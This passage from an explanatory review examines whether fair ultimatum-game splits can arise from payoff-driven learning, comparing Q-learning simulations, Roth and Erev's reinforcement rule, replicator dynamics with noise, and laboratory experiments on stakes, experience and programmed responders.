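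### Two roles and two sets of accounts

In the main ultimatum simulation, the players swap roles every round, so each earns as much over time from low play as from fair play. A player who cared about total reward would gain almost nothing from playing fair.

Suppose that one refusal would move both players to equal splits in both roles from the next round on. If the responder accepts the low offer, and low play continues, its total is (0.3 + 0.7γ)/(1 − γ²). If it refuses, its total is 0.5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if

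0.5γ(1 + γ) > 0.3 + 0.7γ

which rearranges to

(γ − 1)(0.5γ + 0.3) > 0

The first factor is negative for every γ below 1 and the second is positive, so the condition never holds. The same is true for any offer below one half. A player loses more than they gain from a refusal that leads to equal splits in both roles, however patient they are.

A selfish player might hope to do better by receiving half as responder while still offering only 0.3 as proposer. If the partner tolerated this, a single refusal would be worthwhile when γ² exceeds 0.6, or γ exceeds about 0.77. The exponent is 2 because the player's next turn as responder comes two rounds later. But the partner has the same incentive to refuse. If both succeed, they end up with equal splits and neither has gained.

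Yet alternating pairs reached equal splits about as readily as pairs with fixed roles. The separate Q-tables for the two roles probably explain this. Each update draws on the highest Q in the next state, but a player who responds in this round will propose in the next one. The outcome depends on which table supplies that future value. With γ at 0.9, the responder's totals would be:

| Source of the future value | Steady low play | Steady fair play | One refusal, then fair play |
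|---|---|---|---|
| The table for the next role | about 4.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| The table for the same role | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |

Refusing is worthwhile only in the second case. The boundary calculation in Zheng and colleagues' appendix points to that case, though their printed update rule does not specify the table. They value steady low play for the proposer at 0.7/(1 − γ), or 7 when γ is 0.9, as if the player proposed in every round. If the value carried over between roles, the figure would be about 5.1.

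On this reading, a player counts its payoffs separately for each of its two roles. It tries to earn more as responder even if it will lose the same amount as proposer. The player still learns from payoff, but it doesn't maximise its total reward, and a program that carried value from one role to the other might not become fair. The version with fixed roles avoids this problem, which is another reason to give it more weight.

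### Why one half and not some other share

Even with fixed roles and plenty of patience, the gain from refusing does not single out an equal split. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) gives the original version of a general result about this, the folk theorem. In an infinitely repeated game with little enough discounting, Nash equilibria can produce every combination of payoffs that is both feasible and individually rational. A combination is feasible if the players can reach it by some mixture of the game's outcomes, and individually rational if neither player gets less than it could secure on its own.

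*Test-then-Punish* (2026) states the theorem using the grim trigger, a common way to prove such results. The players follow an agreed pattern until someone deviates, then switch permanently to a punishment that is itself an equilibrium of the single-round game.

A version for the ultimatum game is easy to construct. Suppose the responder's agreed share is x, and it refuses anything less. If it ever accepts less, the proposer offers next to nothing from then on, and the responder accepts that too. If the responder accepts an offer y below x, it gets y once and almost nothing later. If it refuses, it gets nothing now and x in every later round, which is worth γx/(1 − γ). When γ is at least one half, this is at least x and therefore more than y. The responder therefore does better by refusing, and the proposer does best to offer x.

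This argument works as well for x = 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 as it does for x = 0.5. Repetition can therefore explain how an equal split lasts, but it can also explain how a 90 to 10 split lasts.

In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the short menu of offers removes most of these possibilities, but not all. A pair could still alternate between 0.3 and 0.5, giving the responder 0.4 on average. The programs remember one round, which is enough for that pattern, but the pairs settled on one offer or the other. The equal split therefore results from the learning process and the menu together.

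There is also a selfish argument for one half that doesn't depend on the menu. Suppose the responder wants a share x and the proposer wants to give a smaller share y. By the earlier reasoning, the responder can afford to hold out as long as γᵏ is above y/x, and the proposer as long as it is above (1 − x)/(1 − y). The responder can last longer if y/x is the smaller of the two, which means that

y(1 − y) < x(1 − x)

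The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half. When two players prefer different splits, the one whose preferred split is closer to equal can therefore hold out longer. For example, a responder who wants 0.5 can outlast a proposer who offers 0.4, and a proposer who offers 0.5 can outlast a responder who wants 0.6.

This argument assumes that both players are equally patient and able to work out each other's limits. The advantage also shrinks as the share approaches one half, with the product rising only from 0.2475 at a share of 0.45 to 0.25 at 0.5. Learners who explore at random might never notice such a small difference, and a simulation with only three offers can't show whether they would.

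The trust game provides some evidence that the same kind of learner will accept unequal divisions. Zheng and colleagues varied the factor by which the invested money grows and the share that a trustworthy partner returns. They fixed the share before each run, so the learners decided only whether to invest and whether to repay. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, trust and repayment appeared once the returned share was large enough for the investor not to lose money, which is one third when the money triples. They could become common at shares up to about one half, and disappeared above about 0.8. Zheng and colleagues interpret the upper limits as a sign that people want a fair division, but the learners had no such desire, and trust and repayment also appeared at divisions that favour the trustee.

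*A brief review* describes a fairness model in which players on a two-dimensional grid learned whether to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold, instead of choosing from a fixed list of offers. Two settings controlled the size of these adjustments, and fairness increased when the two were out of balance. Without the list, fairness therefore depended on another choice by the modellers, the values of these settings.

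### What the proposer can see

In the original simulation, the proposer sees the threshold that the responder used in the previous round. A real proposer usually learns only whether the offer succeeded. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, finished by the same group in September 2026, includes a version where the proposer's state is only its own last offer. The responder still sees both players' previous choices. Roles are fixed, and the three offers and the learning settings are those that had produced about 85 per cent equal splits.

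When both players learned from payoff alone, nearly all proposers offered 0.3 and nearly all responders accepted it. The paper states that the new set-up "completely suppresses the emergence of fairness".

A refusal still reaches this proposer as a payoff of zero. However, the proposer is in the same state after a refused low offer as after an accepted one, so it cannot learn to raise its offer specifically after a refusal. It can only become less inclined to make low offers in general, and this happens slowly. In the earlier example, one refusal reduced a settled proposer's estimate for the low offer from 7 to 6.75. Here the proposer stays in the same state, where the low offer still has a value of 7, so the new estimate is:

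0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 7) = 6.3 + 0.63 = 6.93

The responder would have to hold out for longer to have the same effect, and it can refuse only a limited number of times.

This is stronger evidence against "reward alone" than any of the arguments about labels, because only the proposer's information had changed. Both players pursued payoff as before, with the same patience and the same partner.

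However, the test removes more information than realism requires. A real proposer remembers whether the last offer succeeded and could learn from that to raise the next one. A more realistic state would contain the last offer and the responder's answer, but not the threshold. Such a proposer might even be fairer than the original, because it would not see that a responder who received 0.5 would have accepted 0.3. The published comparison covers only the two extremes, so it shows that information matters but not how much a proposer needs to learn to make fair offers.

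### Adding a preference for equality

The main purpose of the September 2026 paper is to study learners that want something besides their own payoff. Each player has two Q-tables, this time for two objectives instead of two roles. The first records payoffs in the usual way. The second records an extra reward, r, which both players receive whenever their payoffs are equal. To choose an action, a player combines them:

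combined Q = (1 − ω) × payoff Q + ω × fairness Q

The weight ω runs from 0 to 1, and at 0 only payoff counts, as in the original model. One passage of the paper gives this case as ω = 1, which is a misprint. The player updates each table separately, using the best next action for that table's objective. Future value in the payoff table is therefore calculated as if the player would pursue only payoff from then on, although the player actually follows the combined estimate.

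When both players see the full state, a small weight on equality makes little difference, and some pairs still end in low play. Unsurprisingly, as ω or r increases, low offers disappear and proposers always offer half. More surprisingly, the responders' thresholds are mostly 0.5 at first, fall to 0.3 at moderate weights, and return to 0.5 at high ones.

The paper examines three weights with r at 0.2. At ω = 0.2, the responder's threshold of 0.5 still keeps payoff-seeking proposers from cutting their offers. At ω = 0.5, proposers offer half even without that threshold, because a lower offer would lose them the fairness reward. The threshold then matters only when a proposer happens to make a low offer while exploring. Accepting an offer of 0.3 is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the responder. Refusing gives both players zero, which counts as equal, so it earns the fairness reward and is worth 0.5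 × 0.2 = 0.10. Accepting is worth more, and most responders, whom the paper calls "forgiving", keep a low threshold.

At ω = 0.8, the same acceptance is worth only 0.06 and the refusal 0.16, so responders mostly go back to a threshold of 0.5. By this simple calculation, the change should come at ω = 0.6, between the two weights. A larger r should make the change come earlier, and in the simulations it does.

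The calculation also shows that a failed deal, in which both players get nothing, earns as much fairness reward as an equal split, even though the split would leave both better off. When only fairness counts, responders therefore choose all three thresholds about equally often, including 0.8, which makes an offer of half fail.

The same preference matters much more when the proposer sees only its own last offer. The proposer still learns from payoff alone, and only the responder has the fairness objective. As r and ω increase, the pair moves from low offers to equal splits. Because the responder gains something immediately from refusing a low offer, it can keep refusing before offers improve, and eventually even this poorly informed proposer learns that low offers fail. So when the proposer knows little, the group's own model reaches fair splits by adding the kind of motive that *Decoding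 fairness* had called unnecessary.

### The limits that the group concedes

*A brief review* repeats the claim that outside factors are unnecessary, but it names the choice of state as a central unsolved problem. Real people have incomplete information, notice only part of what happens and can keep only a limited amount in mind. They also differ in what they know and how they use it. The review acknowledges that most current models take too little account of these limits.

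The review gives an example from a different problem, in which many players each choose between two options and those in the minority win. In early learning models, players saw only their own past choices, and the numbers choosing each option kept fluctuating widely because the players lacked the information they needed to coordinate.

Giving learners more information makes their tables much larger. If players could divide the sum to the nearest hundredth, there would be 101 possible offers and 101 possible thresholds. Even with a memory of only one round, a table for one role would then need 101³ entries, just over a million, instead of 27. No person could try each combination even once. The review therefore calls for ways to reduce the information in a state to what people plausibly use and, like the original paper, for behavioural tests of the approach.

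## Learning from payoffs against changing opponents

Most ultimatum experiments pair strangers. A responder who refuses a stranger's offer can't expect a better one from the same person later, so the Q-learners' reason for refusing doesn't apply. Payoff learning can still keep offers well above the minimum. When a responder refuses a low offer, the proposer loses much more than the responder does, so proposers learn to avoid low offers before responders learn to accept them.

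### The unequal cost of a refusal

Suppose players divide ten units, and everyone starts by choosing offers and thresholds at random from 1 to 9. An offer of 1 is accepted only by the one responder in nine whose threshold is 1, so it earns the proposer 9 × 1/9 = 1 on average. An offer of 5 is accepted by five responders in nine and earns 5 × 5/9, or about 2.78. Offering 1 instead of 5 earns the proposer about 1.78 less per round.

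A responder with a threshold of 1 accepts everything and earns 5 on average. A responder with a threshold of 2 refuses only the offer of 1 and earns about 4.89. The responder therefore loses 0.11 per round by refusing the lowest offer, a sixteenth of what the proposer loses by making it.

The responder's loss shrinks further as proposers make the lowest offer less often. Once they make it in only one round in a hundred, a responder who refuses it loses an average of 0.01 per round, and a learner guided by payoffs will hardly react to so small a loss. *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) gives this as the reason that play in the ultimatum game stays far from the subgame-perfect outcome. *Relative versus absolute speed of adjustment in strategic environments* reports a laboratory test of this idea in which experimenters varied how much experience each side had.

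A responder of this kind isn't holding out for more. It refuses low offers because it has had little occasion to learn not to.

### A rule that only adds up payoffs

Roth and Erev used a simpler learning rule than Q-learning. Each player has a number for every action, called its propensity. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the action it has just used:

new propensity = old propensity + payoff

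The player then chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the total propensity. If an action has a propensity of 3 and all the propensities add up to 12, the player chooses it with a probability of one quarter.

The rule reproduces two patterns that psychologists have found in people and animals. Choices that have been rewarded become more frequent, and learning is fast at first, then slows. The rule has no discount factor and no memory of the previous round. The proposer does not see the responder's threshold, because Roth and Erev excluded any information that players in the experiments did not have.

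Suppose each player's nine propensities start at 1.11, so they add up to 10, the starting total in Roth and Erev's simulations. In the first round, a proposer offers 1 to a responder whose threshold is 4. The deal fails and both earn nothing, so no propensity changes, and each player still has an 11 per cent chance of choosing any given action.

In the second round, the proposer offers 4 to a new responder whose threshold is 3. The responder accepts, and the proposer keeps 6. The proposer's propensity for offering 4 rises to 7.11 out of a total of 16, so it will now make that offer 44 per cent of the time and each of the others 7 per cent. The responder, in its first round, earns 4. Its propensity for a threshold of 3 rises to 5.11 out of 14, so the probability that it uses that threshold rises to 37 per cent, and the probability of each other threshold falls to 8 per cent.

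The failed offer of 1 carried no penalty, so it became less likely only when a different offer earned something. Refusing also earned nothing, and under this rule it never can. A high threshold survives because a responder using it still accepts good offers and earns rewards from them. For example, a responder with a threshold of 4 who receives an offer of 5 adds 5 to its propensity for that threshold, although a threshold of 1 would have earned just as much.

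Roth and Erev ran the rule from random starting propensities, with the same two learners playing each other throughout each run. In one version, a player permanently dropped any action whose probability fell below 1 per cent. After 100,000 rounds, the most common offer was 4 in 23 of 100 runs, 3 in 19, 5 (the equal split) in 18, 2 in 17, and 1 (the subgame-perfect offer) in only 5. The average offer across all runs was about 4, close to people's average offer. But people's offers cluster at one half, while the simulated pairs' offers varied widely.

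Generous offers can also shrink over time. In another version, players spread a little of each payoff to neighbouring actions, so that no offer close to a popular one could disappear, and all propensities shrank by 0.1 per cent per round, which gave recent payoffs more weight. After 100,000 rounds, the most common offer was 2 in 80 of the 100 runs, and in another 12 runs it was 1. When Roth and Erev continued five runs to a million rounds, all five reached an offer of 1.

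The versions hardly differed before round 10,000, and no laboratory experiment lasts nearly that long. Roth and Erev therefore argued that economists should pay more attention to what learners do after the first rapid changes, and less to where they would end up after unlimited time. They noted that none of the annual labour markets Roth had studied went more than fifty years without a substantial change in its rules or circumstances. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of experiments, but it also means that generous offers may be a stage in slow learning rather than its end result.

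### Ten rounds in four countries

The data came from an experiment that Alvin Roth and three colleagues published in 1991, with players in Israel, Japan, Slovenia (then part of Yugoslavia) and the United States. Proposers divided 1,000 tokens in steps of 5. Everyone played ten rounds in the same role, against a different opponent each time, and learned only the result of their own bargaining.

In the first round, proposers in every country most often demanded 500 of the 1,000 tokens, an equal split. By the tenth round, the most common demand was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel, and demands in Japan clustered at 550 and 600. The countries had grown less alike with experience, and none had come close to the subgame-perfect demand of 995 or 1,000.

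To simulate this, Roth and Erev rounded the offers to whole units out of ten and set the starting propensities from each country's first two rounds. Ten simulated proposers then met ten simulated responders in rotation. The table gives the starting offers, each offer's average earnings at Roth and Erev's smoothed acceptance rates for those two rounds, and the share of simulations in which the most common offer had fallen below half. The last two columns are for the version that drops rare actions.

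| Country | First offers of 5 | First offers of 4 | Earned by offering 5 | Earned by offering 4 | Below half by round 10 | Below half by round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 37% | 28% | 4.6 | 5.5 | 47% | 83% |
| Japan | 34% | 22% | 4.1 | 4.2 | 13% | 28% |
| United States | 50% | 28% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9% | 45% |
| Slovenia | 60% | 20% | 4.1 | 4.9 | 0% | 12% |

Israeli proposers earned clearly more by offering 4 than by offering 5, and many already offered 4. In a typical Israeli simulation, 4 overtook 5 by about the fourth round. Slovenian proposers would have gained nearly as much by switching from 5 to 4, but three times as many of them started at 5 as at 4. Under this rule an offer gains weight only when someone makes it, so 5, the more common offer, stayed ahead for hundreds of rounds even though it earned less.

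The simulations fit Japan less well. Japanese proposers earned almost the same from either offer in the first two rounds, so the simulated proposers had little payoff difference to learn from, yet the real ones changed their offers. Roth and Erev's rounding hides part of this shift because it counts a demand of 550 as an equal split. By round 1,000, however, the simulated Americans had moved to offers below half more often than the simulated Japanese, whereas the real players had shown the opposite pattern by round ten.

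Roth and Erev suggested that players in different countries brought different perceptions of the game, or of their fellow citizens, and then learned in much the same way. They did not try to explain why play started differently across the countries. In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner explained the main features of the same results without learning, by assuming that players care about each other's earnings as well as their own. They estimated that responders in all four countries, on average, disliked the proposer earning more.

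### Two games in which play does become extreme

A learning rule that kept play moderate in every game would explain little. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, compared the ultimatum game with two games whose subgame-perfect equilibria are about as lopsided. People approached the equilibrium in those two games but not in the ultimatum game.

In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, each bid for one object that is worth 1,000 tokens to every buyer and nothing to the seller. The seller can accept or reject the highest bid. In equilibrium the price is 995 or 1,000, so the seller takes nearly everything. Markets in all four countries reached this outcome within ten rounds, when about 40 to 70 per cent of bids were at the highest possible prices. A buyer who is outbid earns nothing, so buyers quickly learn to bid more, and a single buyer who holds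 out for a fair price does not affect the outcome.

The best-shot game is closer to the ultimatum game, because it has only two players and the second could punish the first. The first player chooses how much of a shared good to provide, and then the second does. Both benefit from the larger of the two amounts, and each pays for what they provide. In equilibrium the first player provides nothing and the second provides four units, which leaves the first with $3.70 and the second with $0.42. The second player could punish the first by providing nothing, and would lose only $0.42.

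Yet when both players knew all the payoffs, every first player had learned to provide nothing before the tenth round. By then, the second player's most common response was to provide the four units. This game differs from the ultimatum game in how much the first player earns from the safer choice. A first player who provides the four units alone earns only $0.42, so providing nothing is better as long as the second player provides them more than about 11 per cent of the time (0.42 divided by 3.70). Second players would have to refuse almost nine times in ten to change this. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers 5 instead of 1 can still keep 5. Offering 1 is better only if responders accept it more than 56 per cent of the time (5 divided by 9), so far fewer refusals are enough to deter it.

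Roth and Erev's rule reproduced the contrast. Its simulated buyers soon bid the highest price, and its simulated first players in the best-shot game soon provided nothing. Some of Prasnikar and Roth's players knew only their own payoffs, and they moved towards the equilibrium more slowly than those who knew both players' payoffs. The rule also reproduced this difference. By round ten of simulations that began from each group's early choices, first players provided nothing about 80 per cent of the time in the fully informed group and a little over half the time in the other.

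This is the best evidence so far for the payoff account. Anyone who explains ultimatum offers by a general dislike of unequal outcomes must also explain why people in the best-shot game accepted $0.42 while the other player got $3.70, and why they reached that outcome sooner when they could see how unequal it was. The evidence is not decisive, because people may care about fairness and still give way when resisting achieves little.

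### Large populations and small errors

In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) asked whether generous offers could also last in the long run. They modelled two unlimited populations, one of proposers and one of responders, who meet at random to divide a sum of 40. Offers and thresholds run from 1 to 40. Because the populations are so large, a responder who refuses an offer does not noticeably change the offers they receive later.

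The model uses the replicator equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. Write xᵢ for the share of proposers who offer i, πᵢ for what that offer earns on average against the current responders, and π̄ for the average earnings of all proposers. The share then changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

An offer becomes more common if it earns more than average and less common if it earns less. The thresholds follow a similar equation. Gale and colleagues derived the equation by assuming that players dissatisfied with their earnings copy someone else in their population. They noted that other theorists had obtained it from reinforcement rules like Roth and Erev's, so the result doesn't depend on imitation.

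The equation has a flaw for this purpose. If low offers die out completely, responders never find out what refusing them would cost, and a high threshold survives only because nothing tests it. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise. A fraction δ of each population confuses the ultimatum game with some other game and picks up a strategy at random:

dxᵢ/dt = (1 − δ)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δ(1/40 − xᵢ)

The last term keeps every offer in use, however badly it does. When the populations started with all 40 offers and all 40 thresholds equally common, nearly all proposers ended up making the same offer:

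| Proposers' noise | Responders' noise | Settled offer, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The offer depends mainly on the relative size of the two noise levels, not their absolute size. Noise of 0.001 on both sides also gave an offer of 7. The subgame-perfect offer of 1 appeared when responders made far fewer errors than proposers.

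Gale and colleagues expected responders to make more errors than proposers because they have less to lose. In a second set of calculations, they let each side's noise fall as the gap between its best and worst strategies grew. The offer settled at 9 in all sixteen combinations of settings they reported from this start, and responders were between two and three and a half times as noisy as proposers. The upper ratio follows from the stakes, since at an offer of 9 the responder has 9 to lose and the proposer has 31.

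### How drifting thresholds hold offers up

Once nearly all proposers offer 9, every threshold from 1 to 9 earns the responder the same, so errors can spread responders across these thresholds. Gale and colleagues call this drift. Proposers who make low offers by mistake give responders a slight reason to lower their thresholds, but the responders' own errors keep moving some of them back to high ones.

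Only a small share of responders need to insist on 9 to make an offer of 8 unprofitable. A proposer who cuts the offer from 9 to 8 keeps 32 instead of 31 if the responder accepts, so the cut is profitable only if fewer than one responder in 32 insists on 9.

The same indifference made fair play fragile in the Q-learning pairs, but it can help preserve generous offers in a large population with enough noise. Some responders come to accept less while others come to demand more, and the few who demand the most discourage proposers from making low offers, which also protects the other responders.

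Gale and colleagues worked out the balance exactly for a game with only two offers. An equal offer gives both players 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either otherwise. Let x be the share of proposers who make the equal offer and y the share of responders who would accept the low one. Without noise,

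dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

Proposers move towards the equal offer whenever y is below two-thirds, because the low offer then earns less than 2 on average. Responders always move towards accepting the low offer, but the factor 1 − x brings this movement almost to a halt when hardly anyone makes it. Now add a little noise that pulls x and y towards one half, with strength δₚ for proposers and δᵣ for responders. When nearly all offers are equal, both shares can stay constant only if

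δᵣ/δₚ = y(1 − y) / [(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

For y between one half and two-thirds, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. The populations therefore move to the low offer if responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. Above that ratio, equal offers can last, with low offers almost never made and between 50 and 59 per cent of responders willing to accept one.

The result depends on what kind of errors people make. If the low offer gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would earn 2.5 on average against responders who accept it half the time, and random errors could no longer sustain the equal offer. The equal offer would then survive only if confused responders were much more likely to refuse the low offer than to accept it.

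### Why the offers stop short of one half

An equal split can last in the two-offer game, but not in the game with 40 offers. Gale and colleagues also started the 40-offer game with all proposers making the same offer and all responders holding the same threshold, and again let noise depend on the stakes. When both populations started at an equal split of 20, the offer fell to 10. This supports the suspicion that Zheng and colleagues' simulation produced an equal split because it allowed only a few offers.

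Simple arithmetic may explain why an offer of 20 is too high to last. Cutting the offer to 19 raises the proposer's share from 20 to 21, so the cut is unprofitable only if more than one responder in 21 insists on exactly 20. If errors spread responders evenly over thresholds from 1 to 20, one in 20 will insist on it, which is barely enough. Any pressure towards lower thresholds would make the cut profitable. At an offer of 10, a cut is unprofitable if more than one responder in 31 insists on 10, and with an even spread one in ten will.

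Making the errors fairer also hardly changed the settled offer, even when Gale and colleagues had up to 95 per cent of confused players fall back on an equal split. Responders who insist on an equal split of 20 when proposers offer 9 earn nothing, so learning eliminates this behaviour as fast as errors introduce it. Gale and colleagues warned against taking the settled offer of roughly 20 per cent too seriously, since other assumptions about errors would change it. Their main claim was only that learning need not lead to the smallest offer.

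Refusals are also rare in the model once it has settled, because proposers stop making offers that anyone would refuse. Real responders still refuse offers in the last rounds of experiments. Gale and colleagues took this as a sign that the players had not finished learning. That is plausible after ten rounds, but it means the refusals must be explained by whatever dispositions the players brought to the experiment.

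### Where the starting point comes from

In both models, offers cluster at one half only if the players start near it, and in the larger population they eventually move away, though this can take a long time. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes a run of the replicator model in which proposers began by offering about 33 of the 40. The offer eventually fell to 10, but it took some 5,000 periods to move significantly, whereas experimenters commonly regard about ten rounds as ample time to learn.

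This explains why an equal split would persist through an experiment, but it would explain equally well why a 33 to 7 split in the responder's favour would persist. The learning process itself therefore doesn't explain why people choose an equal split.

Ken Binmore, an economist and co-author of both papers, answers that people arrive with habits from everyday bargaining. Outside the laboratory, the person making an offer seldom has all the power. Someone who refuses bad terms may gain a reputation for toughness or find a better deal elsewhere, so people do better if they expect a fairly even division and refuse offers well below it. They follow the same habit in an unfamiliar game that looks like everyday bargaining. Because any split is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the ultimatum game, the habit puts the players at or near an equilibrium, where their payoffs give them little reason to change.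 Gale and colleagues compare this to tipping in a restaurant that one will never visit again. People follow the custom and would feel uncomfortable breaking it, and the loss is too small and too rare for them to learn to stop.

The anger that goes with a refusal is real, but Gale and colleagues regard it as part of the habit, not its cause. They criticise fairness theories because a suitable idea of fairness can be used to justify almost any outcome, and because the theories don't explain where that idea came from.

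One objection is that this reply brings social norms back in. Binmore and Swierzbinski themselves describe the starting habit as a social norm that the experiment's presentation triggers. By the standard of *Decoding fairness*, such a norm is an exogenous factor, and here it selects one half. The criticism of fairness theories also applies to a model whose starting point the modeller can choose. Gale and colleagues concede that their theory, like its rivals, leaves "ample room for maneuver in explaining the data", because one must fit both the starting behaviour and the noise to each experiment. Roth and Erev avoided part of this problem by measuring the starting behaviour, but this left only eight more rounds to test what the learning rule added, and offers moved little in those rounds.

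Binmore could reply that the norm itself emerged as people learned from payoffs over years of repeated dealings. But neither paper simulates that earlier stage, and patient players who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain a 90 to 10 split as well as an equal one. An account of fair bargaining based on payoffs alone would therefore still have to explain why players in the everyday game settle on a fair split rather than another, which is the same problem that arises in the laboratory game.

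## Whether people learn fairness from payoffs

Laboratory experiments can show whether payoffs change the habits people bring to them, but they last only ten to a hundred rounds, too short to show how people acquired those habits. If people learn only from what they earn, responders should not become more inclined to refuse low offers as they gain experience. Proposers should move towards whichever offer pays best, and they should treat a person and a computer program alike if both accept the same offers. Proposers come fairly close to these predictions, but responders often don't.

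### Stakes and experience

For *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games* (1998), Slonim and Roth ran the ultimatum game in the Slovak Republic in 1994, when low wages there let them offer sums that mattered a great deal to the players. The sums ranged from 60 to 1,500 crowns, a factor of 25. Players kept the same role for ten rounds, met a new anonymous opponent each round and learned only their own results.

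| Sum in crowns | Approximate hours of wages | Pairs | Refusals, all offers | Refusals, offers below half | Refusals, offers of 35 to 39.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 24 | 17% | 26% | 41% |
| 300 | 12.5 | 33 | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| 1,500 | 62.5 | 25 | 9% | 14% | 0% |

Some Slovak responders refused offers even when it cost them a lot of money, contrary to the selfish prediction. Three of them turned down 600 of the 1,500 crowns, which was worth 20 to 30 hours of wages. One proposer offered 5 of the 1,000 points in all ten rounds, and responders refused nine times. But responders refused less often when refusing cost them more.

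If responders had learned from their payoffs to weigh the cost of refusing, they should have refused less often in later rounds, especially at high stakes. Slonim and Roth found no reliable change over ten rounds in how often responders refused an offer of a given size, and the gap between high and low stakes did not widen. This is only weak evidence against payoff learning, because a slow learner might not change much in ten rounds. But it suggests that responders were already weighing the cost of refusing when they arrived.

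The effect of stakes is easy to miss because very low offers are rare. Slonim and Roth simulated data with a real effect and found that a test using only the first round would detect it less than one time in twenty. With all ten rounds, the test always detected the difference between the lowest and highest stakes. This may be why earlier single-round comparisons, such as $10 against $100, found little effect.

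Proposers did change with experience. Average first offers were between 42 and 46 per cent of the sum at all three stakes. Among proposers who started at 35 per cent or more, offers then fell in the two higher-stakes groups and stayed level in the lowest. The refusal rates in the table give them a selfish reason to do this. A proposer who offers 37 per cent keeps 63 per cent if the responder accepts. Allowing for refusals, the proposer earns an average of about 37 per cent of the sum at the lowest stakes, 57 per cent at the middle stakes and 63 per cent at the highest. An equal split earns about 50 per cent, so the lower offer earned more only at the two higher stakes.

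Slonim and Roth also simulated the game using Roth and Erev's learning rule, starting from the players' behaviour in the first two rounds. The simulated offers changed more slowly than the real ones but, like them, fell most at the middle stakes and least at the lowest. When they swapped the simulated opponents, the simulated proposers lowered their offers against responders from the higher-stakes sessions and raised them against those from the lowest, regardless of their starting point. Payoff learning therefore explains the change in offers quite well, but only if one takes the responders' refusals as given.

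Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 37 papers. In experiments with larger sums, players offered smaller shares and refused less often. Inexperienced players offered more. The experiments compared also differed in other ways, so the Slovak evidence on stakes is stronger.

*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that responders learn from payoffs. It pooled data from seven papers on repeated play with strangers. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones. A single payoff learner could change this way by chance, if it happened to set a high minimum offer while it was receiving good offers. On average, though, responders with high minimums earn less against strangers than those with low minimums, so payoff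 learners as a group should become more willing to accept low offers.

Cooper and Dutcher also found that a responder was less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been more generous. This is weaker evidence, because Roth and Erev's rule, under which generous offers can reinforce high thresholds, could produce some of the same pattern. Overall, Cooper and Dutcher concluded that reciprocity, in which people return kind treatment and punish unkind treatment, fit the data better than models of adaptive learning or of a fixed taste for certain divisions.

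### Proposers facing programmed responders

When both players are human, each may be learning about the other at the same time. Brenner and Vriend (2003), in *On the Behavior of Proposers in Ultimatum Games*, avoided this by having 59 people in Trento make 100 offers each to computer programs. The players knew that their opponents were programs with fixed behaviour and that they would never meet the same one twice. They also knew that a program which accepted one offer would have accepted any higher one.

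The sum was nine units, and Brenner and Vriend set the acceptance rates so that the smallest offer, 1, earned the proposer the most on average in every version. In the least accepting version, 30 per cent of programs accepted an offer of 1 and 35 per cent accepted an offer of 4, so the proposer earned an average of 8 × 0.30 = 2.4 by offering 1 and 5 × 0.35 = 1.75 by offering 4. In the most accepting version, the rates were 70 and 82 per cent, and the same offers earned averages of 5.6 and 4.1.

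A selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer 1 every time. People started at about 4, and between rounds 10 and 90 their average offer fell by only 0.012 per round in the least accepting version and 0.004 in the other two. At that pace, offers would have needed hundreds more rounds to reach 1. Concern for the responder can't explain this, because no person was responding.

Brenner and Vriend explain this by arguing that even a very good learner would have done much the same. They simulated a proposer that used a nearly optimal method for choosing between options with unknown odds. It also started at 4, and after 100 rounds it never offered 1.

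The proposer's starting point makes sense if it knows only that higher offers are more likely to succeed, and considers every rising set of nine acceptance rates equally likely. The expected acceptance rate for an offer of i is then i/10. An offer of 1 seems to earn 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, while an offer of 4 seems to earn 5 × 0.4 = 2. Low offers look so bad that the proposer has little reason to test them and doesn't discover that they would pay.

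Two simpler learners also failed to reach the smallest offer. One followed Roth and Erev's rule, and the other used direction learning, which raises the offer by one unit after a refusal and lowers it by one after an acceptance. Like the human players, the simulated learners offered more when the programs accepted less often, even though Brenner and Vriend had adjusted the exchange rates to make the monetary incentives the same in all three versions.

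We can't tell from the experiment whether people started at 4 because it was a sensible guess or because they were used to bargaining with other people. In either case, a proposer who keeps making generous offers for a hundred rounds may not want to be generous.

Thinking about offers one has not tried can even make the problem worse, as Vriend (1996), in *Does Reasoning Enhance Learning?*, had shown in theory. Imagine a proposer who reasons that a responder who accepted one offer would have accepted every higher one too, and who credits those higher offers as if it had made them. Suppose it tries each offer n times out of a sum Π, and the responder accepts everything. An offer of x then gets credit from its own n trials and from n trials of each of the x lower offers, which adds up to

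n(x + 1)(Π − x)

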